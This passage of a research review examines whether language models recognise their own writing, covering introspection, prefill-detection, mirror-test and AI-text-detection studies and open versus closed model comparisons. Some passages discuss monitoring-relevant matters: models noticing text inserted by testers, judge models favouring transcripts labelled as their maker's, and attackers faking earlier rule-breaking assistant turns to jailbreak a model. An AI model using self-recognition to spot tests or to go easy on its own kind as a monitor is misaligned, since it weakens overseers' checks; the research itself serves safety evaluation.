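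On AlpacaEval, training made Llama choose its own text as the better of two answers 31 points more often, but Llama did not rank that text higher in a longer list. St. Amand and colleagues think this may be noise, or that Llama, the smallest model, had trouble applying what it learned about two answers to a full ranking. If the second explanation is right, this is another way size could matter.

A fairer test of the effect of size would train the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 equally to distinguish their own text from other models' text of similar quality, then test them on new tasks. If their scores converged, the original gaps would more likely be due to differences in training than in size. If the larger models still did better, that would be much stronger evidence for an effect of size than any comparison of models from different companies that haven't been trained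 to recognise their own text.

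## Direct tests of Claude and GPT models since 2025

Since 2025, researchers have asked newer Claude and GPT models about authorship, but few of their tests measure whether a model recognises its own writing. In some, researchers ask a model whether it meant to say a word, or whether someone has changed its earlier messages. In others, they ask only whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Claude Opus models did best on several of these tests and sometimes seemed to use knowledge of their own style. The largest improvement, from about 50% to above 90%, was in telling AI writing from human writing, which is a different ability from recognising one's own.

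### Asking Claude whether it meant a word

Anthropic's researchers can record and change Claude's internal activity, which outsiders can't do. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used this access to study how nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, judge whether they meant to say something. The experiment had four steps:

1. Lindsey showed Claude a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and asked which word came to mind.
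2. Instead of letting Claude reply, Lindsey filled in a random word, such as "bread", as its answer.
3. In the next turn, Lindsey asked whether Claude had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Claude usually replied that it was an accident.
4. Lindsey repeated the test, but added a vector for "bread" to Claude's internal activity on the sentence, before the word appeared. Claude then disowned the word less often, and sometimes made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

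The vector was Claude's activity just before it answered a request to talk about bread, minus its average activity for 100 other words. Adding the vector only after "bread" had appeared did not have a similar effect. So Claude's reply depended partly on its internal activity before the word appeared, not only on how well the word fitted the sentence. Llama-3.1-70B's reports of prefills similarly depended on its stored record of the question.

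This test is close to self-text recognition but doesn't measure it. Claude judges a single word while it can still see the preceding conversation, and "bread" is an odd response to a sentence about a clock, no matter who gives it. In a standard recognition test, the model sees its text in a new conversation, where none of its activity from writing the text remains, so it could at most work out again what it would have written.

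Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest fall in how often they disowned words, and many of the other models showed a smaller one. The smaller effects are weak evidence because Lindsey reported each model's best result across five vector strengths and a range of layers, using 50 pairs of sentences and words. The best of many noisy results will often look positive even without a real effect. The size of the fall also doesn't measure accuracy, because a model that rarely disowned words to begin with could not show a large fall.

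The two Opus models were the newest and most capable of the nine, but the Claude models differed in too many ways for Lindsey to isolate the cause. Post-training clearly affected the results of some of the study's other tests. Some older Claude models were reluctant to answer questions about their internal states, and versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals did better.

### Telling inserted passages from one's own

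In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used longer passages and asked a question closer to authorship, namely whether models notice when text they didn't write is presented as their own. Safety researchers often insert such text to see how a model continues, and a model that notices may behave differently from one that doesn't.

The researchers wrote 1,527 questions about everyday preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games, with help from GPT-5. They asked each model seven versions of every question and kept the questions that it always answered the same way. Eight models had enough stable preferences for the main test. In that test, the researchers inserted text into the assistant's turn as reasoning, as roughly the first 25 words of an answer, or as a complete earlier answer. They then asked the model whether any of its earlier content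 had been inserted. It had to reply "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

When the inserted text argued against its usual preference, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged it in 9 to 35% of cases, depending on where the text appeared. It never flagged its own unaltered text. For inserted reasoning, where it did best, its balanced score was therefore

(35% + 100%) / 2 ≈ 68%.

Opus 4.5 missed most of the insertions because it claimed to have written nearly everything in its own turn. GPT-5 had the opposite bias and tended to deny authorship when Bai and colleagues showed it single texts from outside the conversation. A model may claim a text more readily when it appears in the model's own turn, though the two results come from different models and tasks.

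With the most helpful prompts, Opus 4.5 caught 95% of the inserted reasoning. Warning models about insertions before they answered also led to more false alarms, so this figure should be read with some caution. Still, the result shows that testing a closed model with a single short question can greatly underestimate its ability.

A model could also flag text because the opinion is unfamiliar, rather than the writing. Three of the four models that beat chance were more likely to flag text that opposed their preference than text that supported it. Two further experiments are better evidence that style matters. Claude models flagged inserted reasoning much more often after Wang and colleagues had a different model rephrase it, and models flagged inserted text less when it was made to imitate their own responses.

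This is some of the best evidence that newer Claude models respond to how they usually write. It would be stronger if the researchers had also asked an unrelated model to find the insertions, because rephrased reasoning may read awkwardly next to the rest of an answer, and any capable model could notice that.

The preference test can't show whether recognition grows with scale. Each model had different stable preferences and so answered different questions, and Wang and colleagues warn that the models' scores are not directly comparable.

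### Misleading cues in longer transcripts

Wang and colleagues also tested models on 17,835 longer transcripts, which included ordinary chats and attempts to fix real software bugs. The model being tested had written some of the assistant's turns, and different models had written others. Opus 4.5 recognised its own work well in the programming transcripts but was near chance on chats. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. When testing Claude models, the researchers left out other Claude models' work, so the results can't show whether Opus 4.5 could tell its own work from, say, Sonnet's.

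Some of the cues had little to do with style. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a programming attempt as their own if it had succeeded, which resembles the quality heuristic. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" to almost all the programming transcripts, including most of its own successful ones. In another case, the testing software had left hidden tags in GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence of authorship, and removing them substantially changed the results.

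Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of transcripts in which the assistant had already begun seriously harmful actions, but this result is also hard to interpret. Models rarely produce such transcripts, so the researchers had no genuine ones for comparison. Opus may have based its answers on the harmful conduct rather than the writing.

In a more controlled experiment, Wang and colleagues took conversations from two public collections and replaced individual assistant turns. They tested 14 models on 2,772 items, and Claude models generally did best. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, an AUROC of 0.80, which means it would rate a randomly chosen replaced turn as more suspicious than a randomly chosen original turn about 80% of the time.

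But all 14 models saw the same conversations, so the original turns were not each model's own writing. The experiment measures how well a model spots a turn that doesn't belong, which is useful in the same situations but isn't self-text recognition. When simply asked to continue, models also seldom remarked that an earlier turn was not theirs, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

### Finding another model's edit

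In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues had one model write a story and a second model change one part of it, then asked the first model to find the changed part. Sometimes the same model wrote the story and changed it. The experiment covered six frontier models and 36,000 stories, and accuracy was consistently above chance.

That baseline can be low. A model guessing at random would pick the right sentence 10% of the time from ten sentences and 5% of the time from twenty, so a model could beat chance and still be wrong in most cases. Accuracy fell as stories got longer, as one would expect with more sentences to choose from, even if the model's sensitivity to the edit stayed the same.

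Accuracy varied substantially between pairs of models. Some models' edits were much easier to find than others', and model A could be good at finding model B's edits while B was poor at finding A's. A single score for each model would hide these differences. Edits near the beginning or end of a story were the hardest to find.

The task involves the model's own writing, but a model could succeed by looking for a sentence that interrupts the plot or changes the tone. In some cases, a model edited its own story. If it found those edits as easily as other models' edits, it would be detecting the disruption rather than a foreign style. Giving the stories to a model that had neither written nor edited them would also help test this.

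### A guessing game about two sources

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *a mirror test for llms*, describes a game that removes the usual labels. In each turn, the model produces one token and then sees it next to a token from another source. In the prompt, the sources appear as "Source 1" and "Source 2", and the model has up to 20 turns to guess which source it is.

Claude Opus 4.6 was almost always right when the other tokens came from a mixture of models. The next version was harder because the other tokens were ones the same model had chosen when asked for tokens outside the game. OpenAI's models failed this version, but Opus 4.6 with reasoning still did well. In one game it produced "Kaleidoscope", "Luminescence" and "Ephemeral", while the other source produced "Cascade", "Harmony" and "Velvet". Opus reasoned that it tended to choose long, ornate words, and guessed correctly.

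This comes close to what Ackerman and Panickssery call true self-recognition, because Opus used information about its own habits to identify its output. But Opus did no better than chance when the other source began by copying its tokens and then continued with similar ones. Opus could have succeeded by sending itself a signal, such as its own name, but it didn't do so consistently.

Newer and more powerful models generally did better at the game, except for Google's, and reasoning helped. But a single token is a very small sample of writing, and a model that tends to choose unusual words has an advantage here that it may not have when it summarises an article.

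### "AI wrote this" and "I wrote this"

In several tests that look like self-recognition, researchers never ask a model about itself. For *Can AI Recognize Its Own Reflection?*, Burger, Talley and Trotter (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in May and June 2025. Each model answered 25 computing questions normally, then again with instructions to write informally and avoid sounding like an AI. The human texts came from textbooks, research papers and teaching materials written before 2020. In a new session, the researchers asked each model whether an AI or a human had written each text.

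| Judge | Human texts labelled AI, of 25 | Own normal answers labelled AI, of 25 | Own disguised answers labelled AI, of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22 | 25 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 24 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 25 | 1 |

GPT-4's perfect result on its own normal answers means little, because it also labelled 22 of the 25 human texts as AI. Averaging its accuracy on the two sets gives (100% + 12%) / 2 = 56%, compared with 84% for both Claude and Gemini. The paper's abstract reports error rates of up to 32% on human writing, but GPT-4's was 88%.

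The results for the disguised answers suggest that the models relied heavily on formality. Claude labelled the human texts as AI more often than its own disguised answers. GPT-4 labelled nearly all the textbooks and papers as AI, but none of Gemini's disguised answers.

The models also showed no special ability to detect their own writing. Claude identified 21 of GPT-4's disguised answers as AI-written but only 4 of its own. By contrast, *I know myself better, but not really greatly* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that six open and closed models detected their own text better than other models' text. These models also had to judge whether a text was by a human or an AI, so a model might do better on its own text because that kind of AI writing is most familiar to it, without connecting the text to itself.

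A model can detect AI writing even when it has no connection to the model that wrote it. In *Can AI spot AI-written stories?*, Kucharski found that Claude could identify stories by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as AI-written. If Claude assumed that it had written any text it identified as AI-written, it would wrongly claim those stories as its own.

### Why newer models detect AI writing better

The rise to above 90% that n8programs reported also concerns AI writing in general. The test used 50 human passages and 50 AI-written counterparts, and models classified each with one word, without reasoning. GPT-3.5 scored 49%, no better than guessing. The 2025 models Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 scored between 62% and 71%, but each score has a margin of error of about nine or ten points, so the three can't be ranked. Pangram, which makes a commercial AI-text detector, suggested the research and supplied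 the dataset and the credits for running the models.

A second experiment suggests why scores rose. When n8programs put four labelled AI passages and four labelled human ones in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy went from 52% to 85%. GPT-4 could evidently use the differences between the two kinds of writing but needed the labels to identify which was AI-written. Newer models may have learned to identify AI writing from training data that contains more of it. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen Plus models rose from 55% to 83% between two versions released two months apart, which also looks more like the result of a change in training than of a gradual increase in capability.

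The gap between Claude and GPT also shrank when the models were given examples. On 1,526 harder passages, GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% without examples and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.9%. With eight examples of each kind, they scored 96.2% and 93.8%, so a few examples were enough to close most of the 14-point gap.

None of this requires a model to recognise its own style. A model that can pick the AI-written text from a pair 95% of the time, and can't otherwise tell authors apart, would score 95% at recognising its own text against human writing but only 50% against another chatbot's. n8programs didn't test models on their own text against another chatbot's.

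### Anthropic's own tests

Developers publish their safety test results in documents called system cards. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview contains two relevant experiments.

One test comes close to measuring self-text recognition. According to *Section 7*, an online summary of part of the card, each model wrote imitation user messages from summaries of conversations, then had to tell transcripts containing its imitations from real ones. Mythos Preview scored 0.35 above chance, Opus 4.6 scored 0.19 above and Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.13 above, while Haiku 4.5 was at chance (−0.01).

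These scores rise with capability, which fits Ackerman and Panickssery's prediction. Mythos Preview seems to have had a harder task, because the imitations it wrote and then judged included realistic details such as natural typing errors. But the models only had to tell real messages from artificial ones, so general skill at detecting AI text could produce the same ranking. Ruling this out would require each model to judge the other models' imitations as well. If Mythos Preview detected those just as easily, its score would not depend on having written the messages.

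The other experiment tested self-preference. Anthropic uses Claude to review transcripts of AI behaviour and wanted to know whether it would be lenient towards other Claude models. The researchers told each judge model that a transcript came from either Claude or another company's model, then asked it to rate how safe the behaviour was. All the transcripts actually came from a smaller Claude model that was not among the judges. Anthropic chose this design so that a judge's ability to recognise its own work would not affect the result.

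Haiku 4.5 favoured transcripts labelled as Claude's. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favoured them by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and an earlier version of Mythos Preview by less than 0.1. So a newer Claude model that recognised its own work might not favour it much just because it was its own. It could still prefer the style, but this test was not designed to measure that.

### Which generations researchers have tested

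The table lists the Claude and GPT models for which these studies report results.

| Study | What the model had to judge | Claude models | GPT models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* | Whether it meant to say a word | Nine, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1 | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Whether earlier assistant turns were its own | Include Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Include GPT-5.2 |
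| *a mirror test for llms* | Which of two sources of tokens it was | Include Opus 4.6 | Several OpenAI models |
| Burger and colleagues | Whether an AI or a human wrote a text | Sonnet 4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| n8programs | Whether an AI or a human wrote a text | Include Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.6 | From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.5 |
| *Section 7* | Whether user messages were real or imitations | Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | None |

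GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both from April 2026, are the most recent models in these studies, but they were tested only on whether a text is AI-written or artificial. The newest models tested on questions about their own output are Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The newest models in standard recognition tests against other models' texts are older still: Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the 21-model comparison and GPT-5 in the study by Bai and colleagues.

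## What can be carried from open-weight to closed models

Outsiders can't repeat on Claude or GPT what Ackerman and Panickssery did inside Llama3-8b-Instruct, so most claims about how closed models recognise their own text depend on an argument from similarity. Ackerman and Panickssery did not set the argument out formally, but it needs roughly these steps:

1. Post-training gave Llama3-8b-Instruct its ability to recognise its own text.
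2. The makers of Claude and GPT post-train their models in a similar way.
3. Claude and GPT models therefore have the ability too, and it works by similar means.

For the first premise, there is good evidence of when self-recognition appears but poor evidence of what causes it. The Llama base model performed at chance, and OLMo-3's entropy signal appeared only after supervised fine-tuning. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute self-recognition to the model's exposure to its own output, but OLMo-3 seems to have acquired its signal from training mostly on other models' answers.

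This uncertainty makes the second premise hard to check. If any assistant training is enough, Claude and GPT models clearly qualify. If the cause is something narrower, such as how many of its own answers a model was rewarded for, the answer depends on training details that the companies don't publish. G. and Lindsey think that reinforcement learning on a model's own answers could produce a different kind of recognition from the one they measured. A closed model that had much more of this training than Llama might recognise its own text better, or in a different way.

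Even if both premises are true, the conclusion could be false, because similar training need not produce the same internal mechanism. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) tested 25 open-weight models from 14 developers for a "self-index", an internal mark that sets a model's own messages apart from the rest of the conversation, and found it in only 13. If closed models were a random sample of the same population, each would have between about a 33% and a 70% chance of having the mark. The mark also isn't evidence that a model recognises its own writing, since the text in the model's turn did not have to be written by that model.

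### Behaviour, size and mechanism

The prediction combines three claims about closed models, and each needs a different kind of access.

| What might carry over | What a test needs | Who can run it on a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: the model can pick out its own text | Sending text and receiving answers | Anyone with access to the service |
| Size trend: larger models do it better | Several models of known size with similar training | The maker, or outsiders if it publishes the sizes |
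| Mechanism: the same kind of internal activity produces the answer | Reading and changing internal activity | The maker |

Researchers can test Claude and GPT directly, as St. Amand and colleagues did, so they don't need to infer those models' behaviour from Llama's. They need to rely on similarity to Llama mainly for questions about model size and mechanism.

To explain how a model recognises its own writing, a researcher needs to both read its internal activity and change it. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) used 8,192 news articles with human-written summaries to test whether a simple classifier could tell model-written summaries from human ones by internal activity alone. It found a strong signal even in very short summaries, and the signal was about equally clear in most layers. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether Llama uses such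 information, Ackerman and Panickssery had to remove the "self" vector and see whether the answers changed.

Llama's vector can't be copied into Claude, because a direction has meaning only within the network it came from. It may not even stay the same within one network. G. and Lindsey compared the directions that track entropy and surprise in the Llama-3.1-70B base model with those in the assistant, and found them nearly perpendicular in all 80 layers. The assistant's own directions differed almost as much between conversations containing its own turns and conversations containing another model's. The overall arrangement of the directions partly survived between the base model and the assistant, so a mechanism might carry over in form while its directions change. In that case, researchers could reuse the procedure for finding the vector, but Anthropic or OpenAI would have to run it on its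 own models.

The same limit applies to the safety measure that Ackerman and Panickssery propose. Some attackers fill a prompt with fake earlier answers in which the assistant breaks its rules. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest adding the self vector to the model's real output and subtracting it from the user's text, so that the model no longer treats the fakes as its own. In a closed model, only the developer could do this, and only after finding a vector that works in that model.

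### What closed services return

Some of the clearest results for small models depended on token probabilities, because the models' answers alone did not show what they could do. The newest closed models provide these probabilities less consistently than earlier ones did.

- **OpenAI:** According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can't request token probabilities when a model reasons before answering. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow reasoning to be switched off, but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do.
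- **Anthropic:** Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's service use Claude. It ignores requests for token probabilities and always leaves that field of the response empty.
- **Google:** Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced token probabilities for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI service. In a later post on Google's developer forum, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported that they had stopped working for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. Another user, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, could get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from the two newer models.

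A model might give "Yes" a probability of 0.97 for its own text and 0.93 for another author's. Its most probable answer is "Yes" both times, so researchers without access to token probabilities could miss the difference.

They can recover part of the difference from answers alone if the model chooses its words at random according to their probabilities. That is roughly what happens at a temperature of 1, and Anthropic now rejects lower settings for Claude 4.7 and later models. Over 1,000 texts of each kind, the model would claim about 97% of its own and 93% of the others. The standard error of the difference would be

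√(0.97 × 0.03 / 1,000 + 0.93 × 0.07 / 1,000) ≈ 0.01,

so a gap of 0.04 would be easy to detect. The balanced score would still be only 52%. Recovering the comparison for a single pair would take far more work. A researcher would have to ask about each text some 460 times to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

When a model reasons before answering, its answer depends on the arguments it writes, so repeated questions measure the result of that reasoning rather than the model's first inclination. Anthropic turns reasoning on by default for its Claude 5 models. Such reasoning could hide a small inclination towards the model's own text if it includes caution about claiming authorship, as GPT-5's written reasoning did.

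Even a service that returns token probabilities may not return enough of them to measure entropy. Dong says the Gemini feature gives the probability of the chosen token and its top alternatives. This is enough to compare "Yes" with "No", but G. and Lindsey's measure sums over every possible token at every position in a stored text. Researchers therefore can't use a service like this to extend G. and Lindsey's comparison across model sizes, the clearest evidence for the prediction about scale, to closed models.

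### Unknown sizes and withdrawn models

Even with full token probabilities, outsiders would have to guess the sizes of most closed models. They can use three substitutes for size, but each also reflects other factors.

Arena Elo can get even the order of sizes wrong, as it does when it ranks Qwen 3.0 80B above Llama 3.1 405B.

Price tiers are probably a better guide to size within one generation. If a company sells small, medium and large versions at the same time, the order of prices is likely to match the order of sizes. But companies also set prices for commercial reasons, and price per token doesn't always track cost per task. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra costs less per task than earlier models in several evaluations, although its price per token is higher. The tiers also give only the order of sizes, so they can't show how much recognition improves when a model doubles in size.

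Release date is the weakest substitute for model size. A company may change the training data, post-training methods and amount of reasoning between releases, as well as the size. If a newer model recognised its own text better, any of these changes could be the reason.

Providers also withdraw closed models. OpenAI announced shutdown dates in July and August 2026 for several GPT-5-series models, including the chat versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. St. Amand and colleagues report that the original providers no longer host several of the models in their 2026 comparison. Other companies still offer some of these, though possibly in a different form under the same name, and the rest are inaccessible.

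St. Amand and colleagues published their texts and results, so anyone can repeat their analysis, but researchers can't run new tests on a model that is no longer available. For example, to find out why GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on fables but lost on news summaries, they would have to swap the prompts between the two tests and use the original versions of both models. Anyone who has kept a copy of an open-weight model can run such a test years later.

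### When models write alike

Recognition tests depend on the model's own text differing from everyone else's. Models from different companies may write so similarly that a model would probably fail even if it could identify its own style.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or an advertisement. The researchers measured how similar the answers were by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Identical texts score 1, and answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored 0.81, and their advertisements for the same phone case shared several phrases. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word.

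These figures overstate how alike the models are. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which are only about 0.11. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the original study's models and found that two answers to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas. A smaller effect remains, since the original study's pairs score above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Neither group collected a reliable set of human answers, so it is unclear whether people would vary more.

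For self-recognition, the more important result in the reanalysis is that two answers to unrelated requests had an average similarity of 0.111 when the same model wrote both and 0.109 when different models did. A model's style alone barely affects the measure, so two models could score 0.8 and still have habits that distinguish their writing.

Other evidence suggests that such habits do remain. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight models on average. That number would be one if every model's answers were completely distinct, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. In an example from G. and Lindsey, Llama and Qwen answered a question in much the same way, yet each had lower entropy on its own answer. So similar writing makes recognition harder but not impossible.

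Jiang and colleagues could not determine why the models write alike, because companies keep their training details private. They suggest that the models may share data sources or have other models' output in their training data. The second possibility includes distillation, in which developers deliberately train a model on another model's answers.

Distillation creates a problem of definition as well as difficulty. Suppose a student model has learned its teacher's style perfectly. It can recognise that style every time, but it can't tell its own text from its teacher's. In a pairwise test with 20 rivals, one of which is the teacher, it would score

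(19 × 100% + 1 × 50%) / 20 = 97.5%.

If nine of the other rivals had also learned that style perfectly, the model would score 75%, even though its knowledge of its own style had not changed. In the individual format, it would label the teacher's texts as its own, and researchers would record a false claim each time.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the test. A judge that favours its own style may favour its teacher's answers just as much, so a broad definition of "self" suits research on biased judges. Research on whether a model could identify an exact copy of itself needs a narrow one. Outsiders seldom know which closed models learned from which, so they can't tell how many of the "other" texts in a test come from close relatives.

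### Comparing open-weight and closed models directly

The strongest evidence that findings carry over from open-weight to closed models comes from patterns that hold across developers. Each of the five open-weight models that G. and Lindsey tested against one another had its lowest entropy on its own answers, though each was trained by a different company. St. Amand and colleagues found the quality heuristic in every format they tried, in both open-weight and closed models.

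St. Amand and colleagues' intercepts, which estimate a model's accuracy against an equally rated model, also allow a direct comparison of open-weight and closed models. The table gives the plain average for each group, with the lowest and highest values in brackets. A model tested both with and without reasoning counts twice.

| Test | Open-weight | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, user's message (11 open-weight, 12 closed) | 0.627 (0.515 to 0.784) | 0.576 (0.440 to 0.750) |
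| Single texts, user's message (11 and 12) | 0.535 (0.490 to 0.583) | 0.546 (0.459 to 0.615) |
| Pairs, assistant turns (4 and 8) | 0.597 (0.502 to 0.719) | 0.599 (0.512 to 0.792) |
| Single texts, assistant turns (4 and 8) | 0.510 (0.497 to 0.529) | 0.519 (0.493 to 0.544) |

The open-weight models have a clear lead only for pairs of texts in the user's message, where they are ahead by 0.05. That gap is smaller than the spread within each group, a standard deviation of about 0.09. With so few models, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 in favour of the closed models to 0.13 in favour of the open-weight ones. For single texts, the closed models are slightly ahead.

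Comparing only the model families named in the prediction gives a similar result. Without reasoning, the average for pairs of texts in the user's message is 0.59 for Llama, 0.57 for Claude and 0.55 for the closed GPT models. For single texts, the order reverses, but all three averages are between 0.55 and 0.56.

These averages are evidence that closed models as a group do not lack whatever ability open-weight models have. For pairs in the user's message, eight of the 12 closed configurations were reliably above chance, compared with nine of the 11 open-weight ones. But the averages are almost useless for predicting how a particular model will do. The four Claude models alone range from 0.482 to 0.722 without reasoning, so finding out whether a new Claude model recognises its own text requires testing it.

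Nor do similar scores imply similar mechanisms. One model could reach 0.58 by recognising its usual phrasing and another by claiming the longer answer.

OpenAI and Google have released open-weight models, GPT-OSS and Gemma, and each probably has more in common with its maker's closed models than Llama does. Researchers could look for a self vector in both and test whether removing it changes the answers. Finding one that worked as it does in Llama would be better evidence about GPT and Gemini than Llama alone can provide. It would not be proof, because models from one company can differ a great deal. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, has a pairwise intercept of 0.690, well above that of any closed GPT model in the study.
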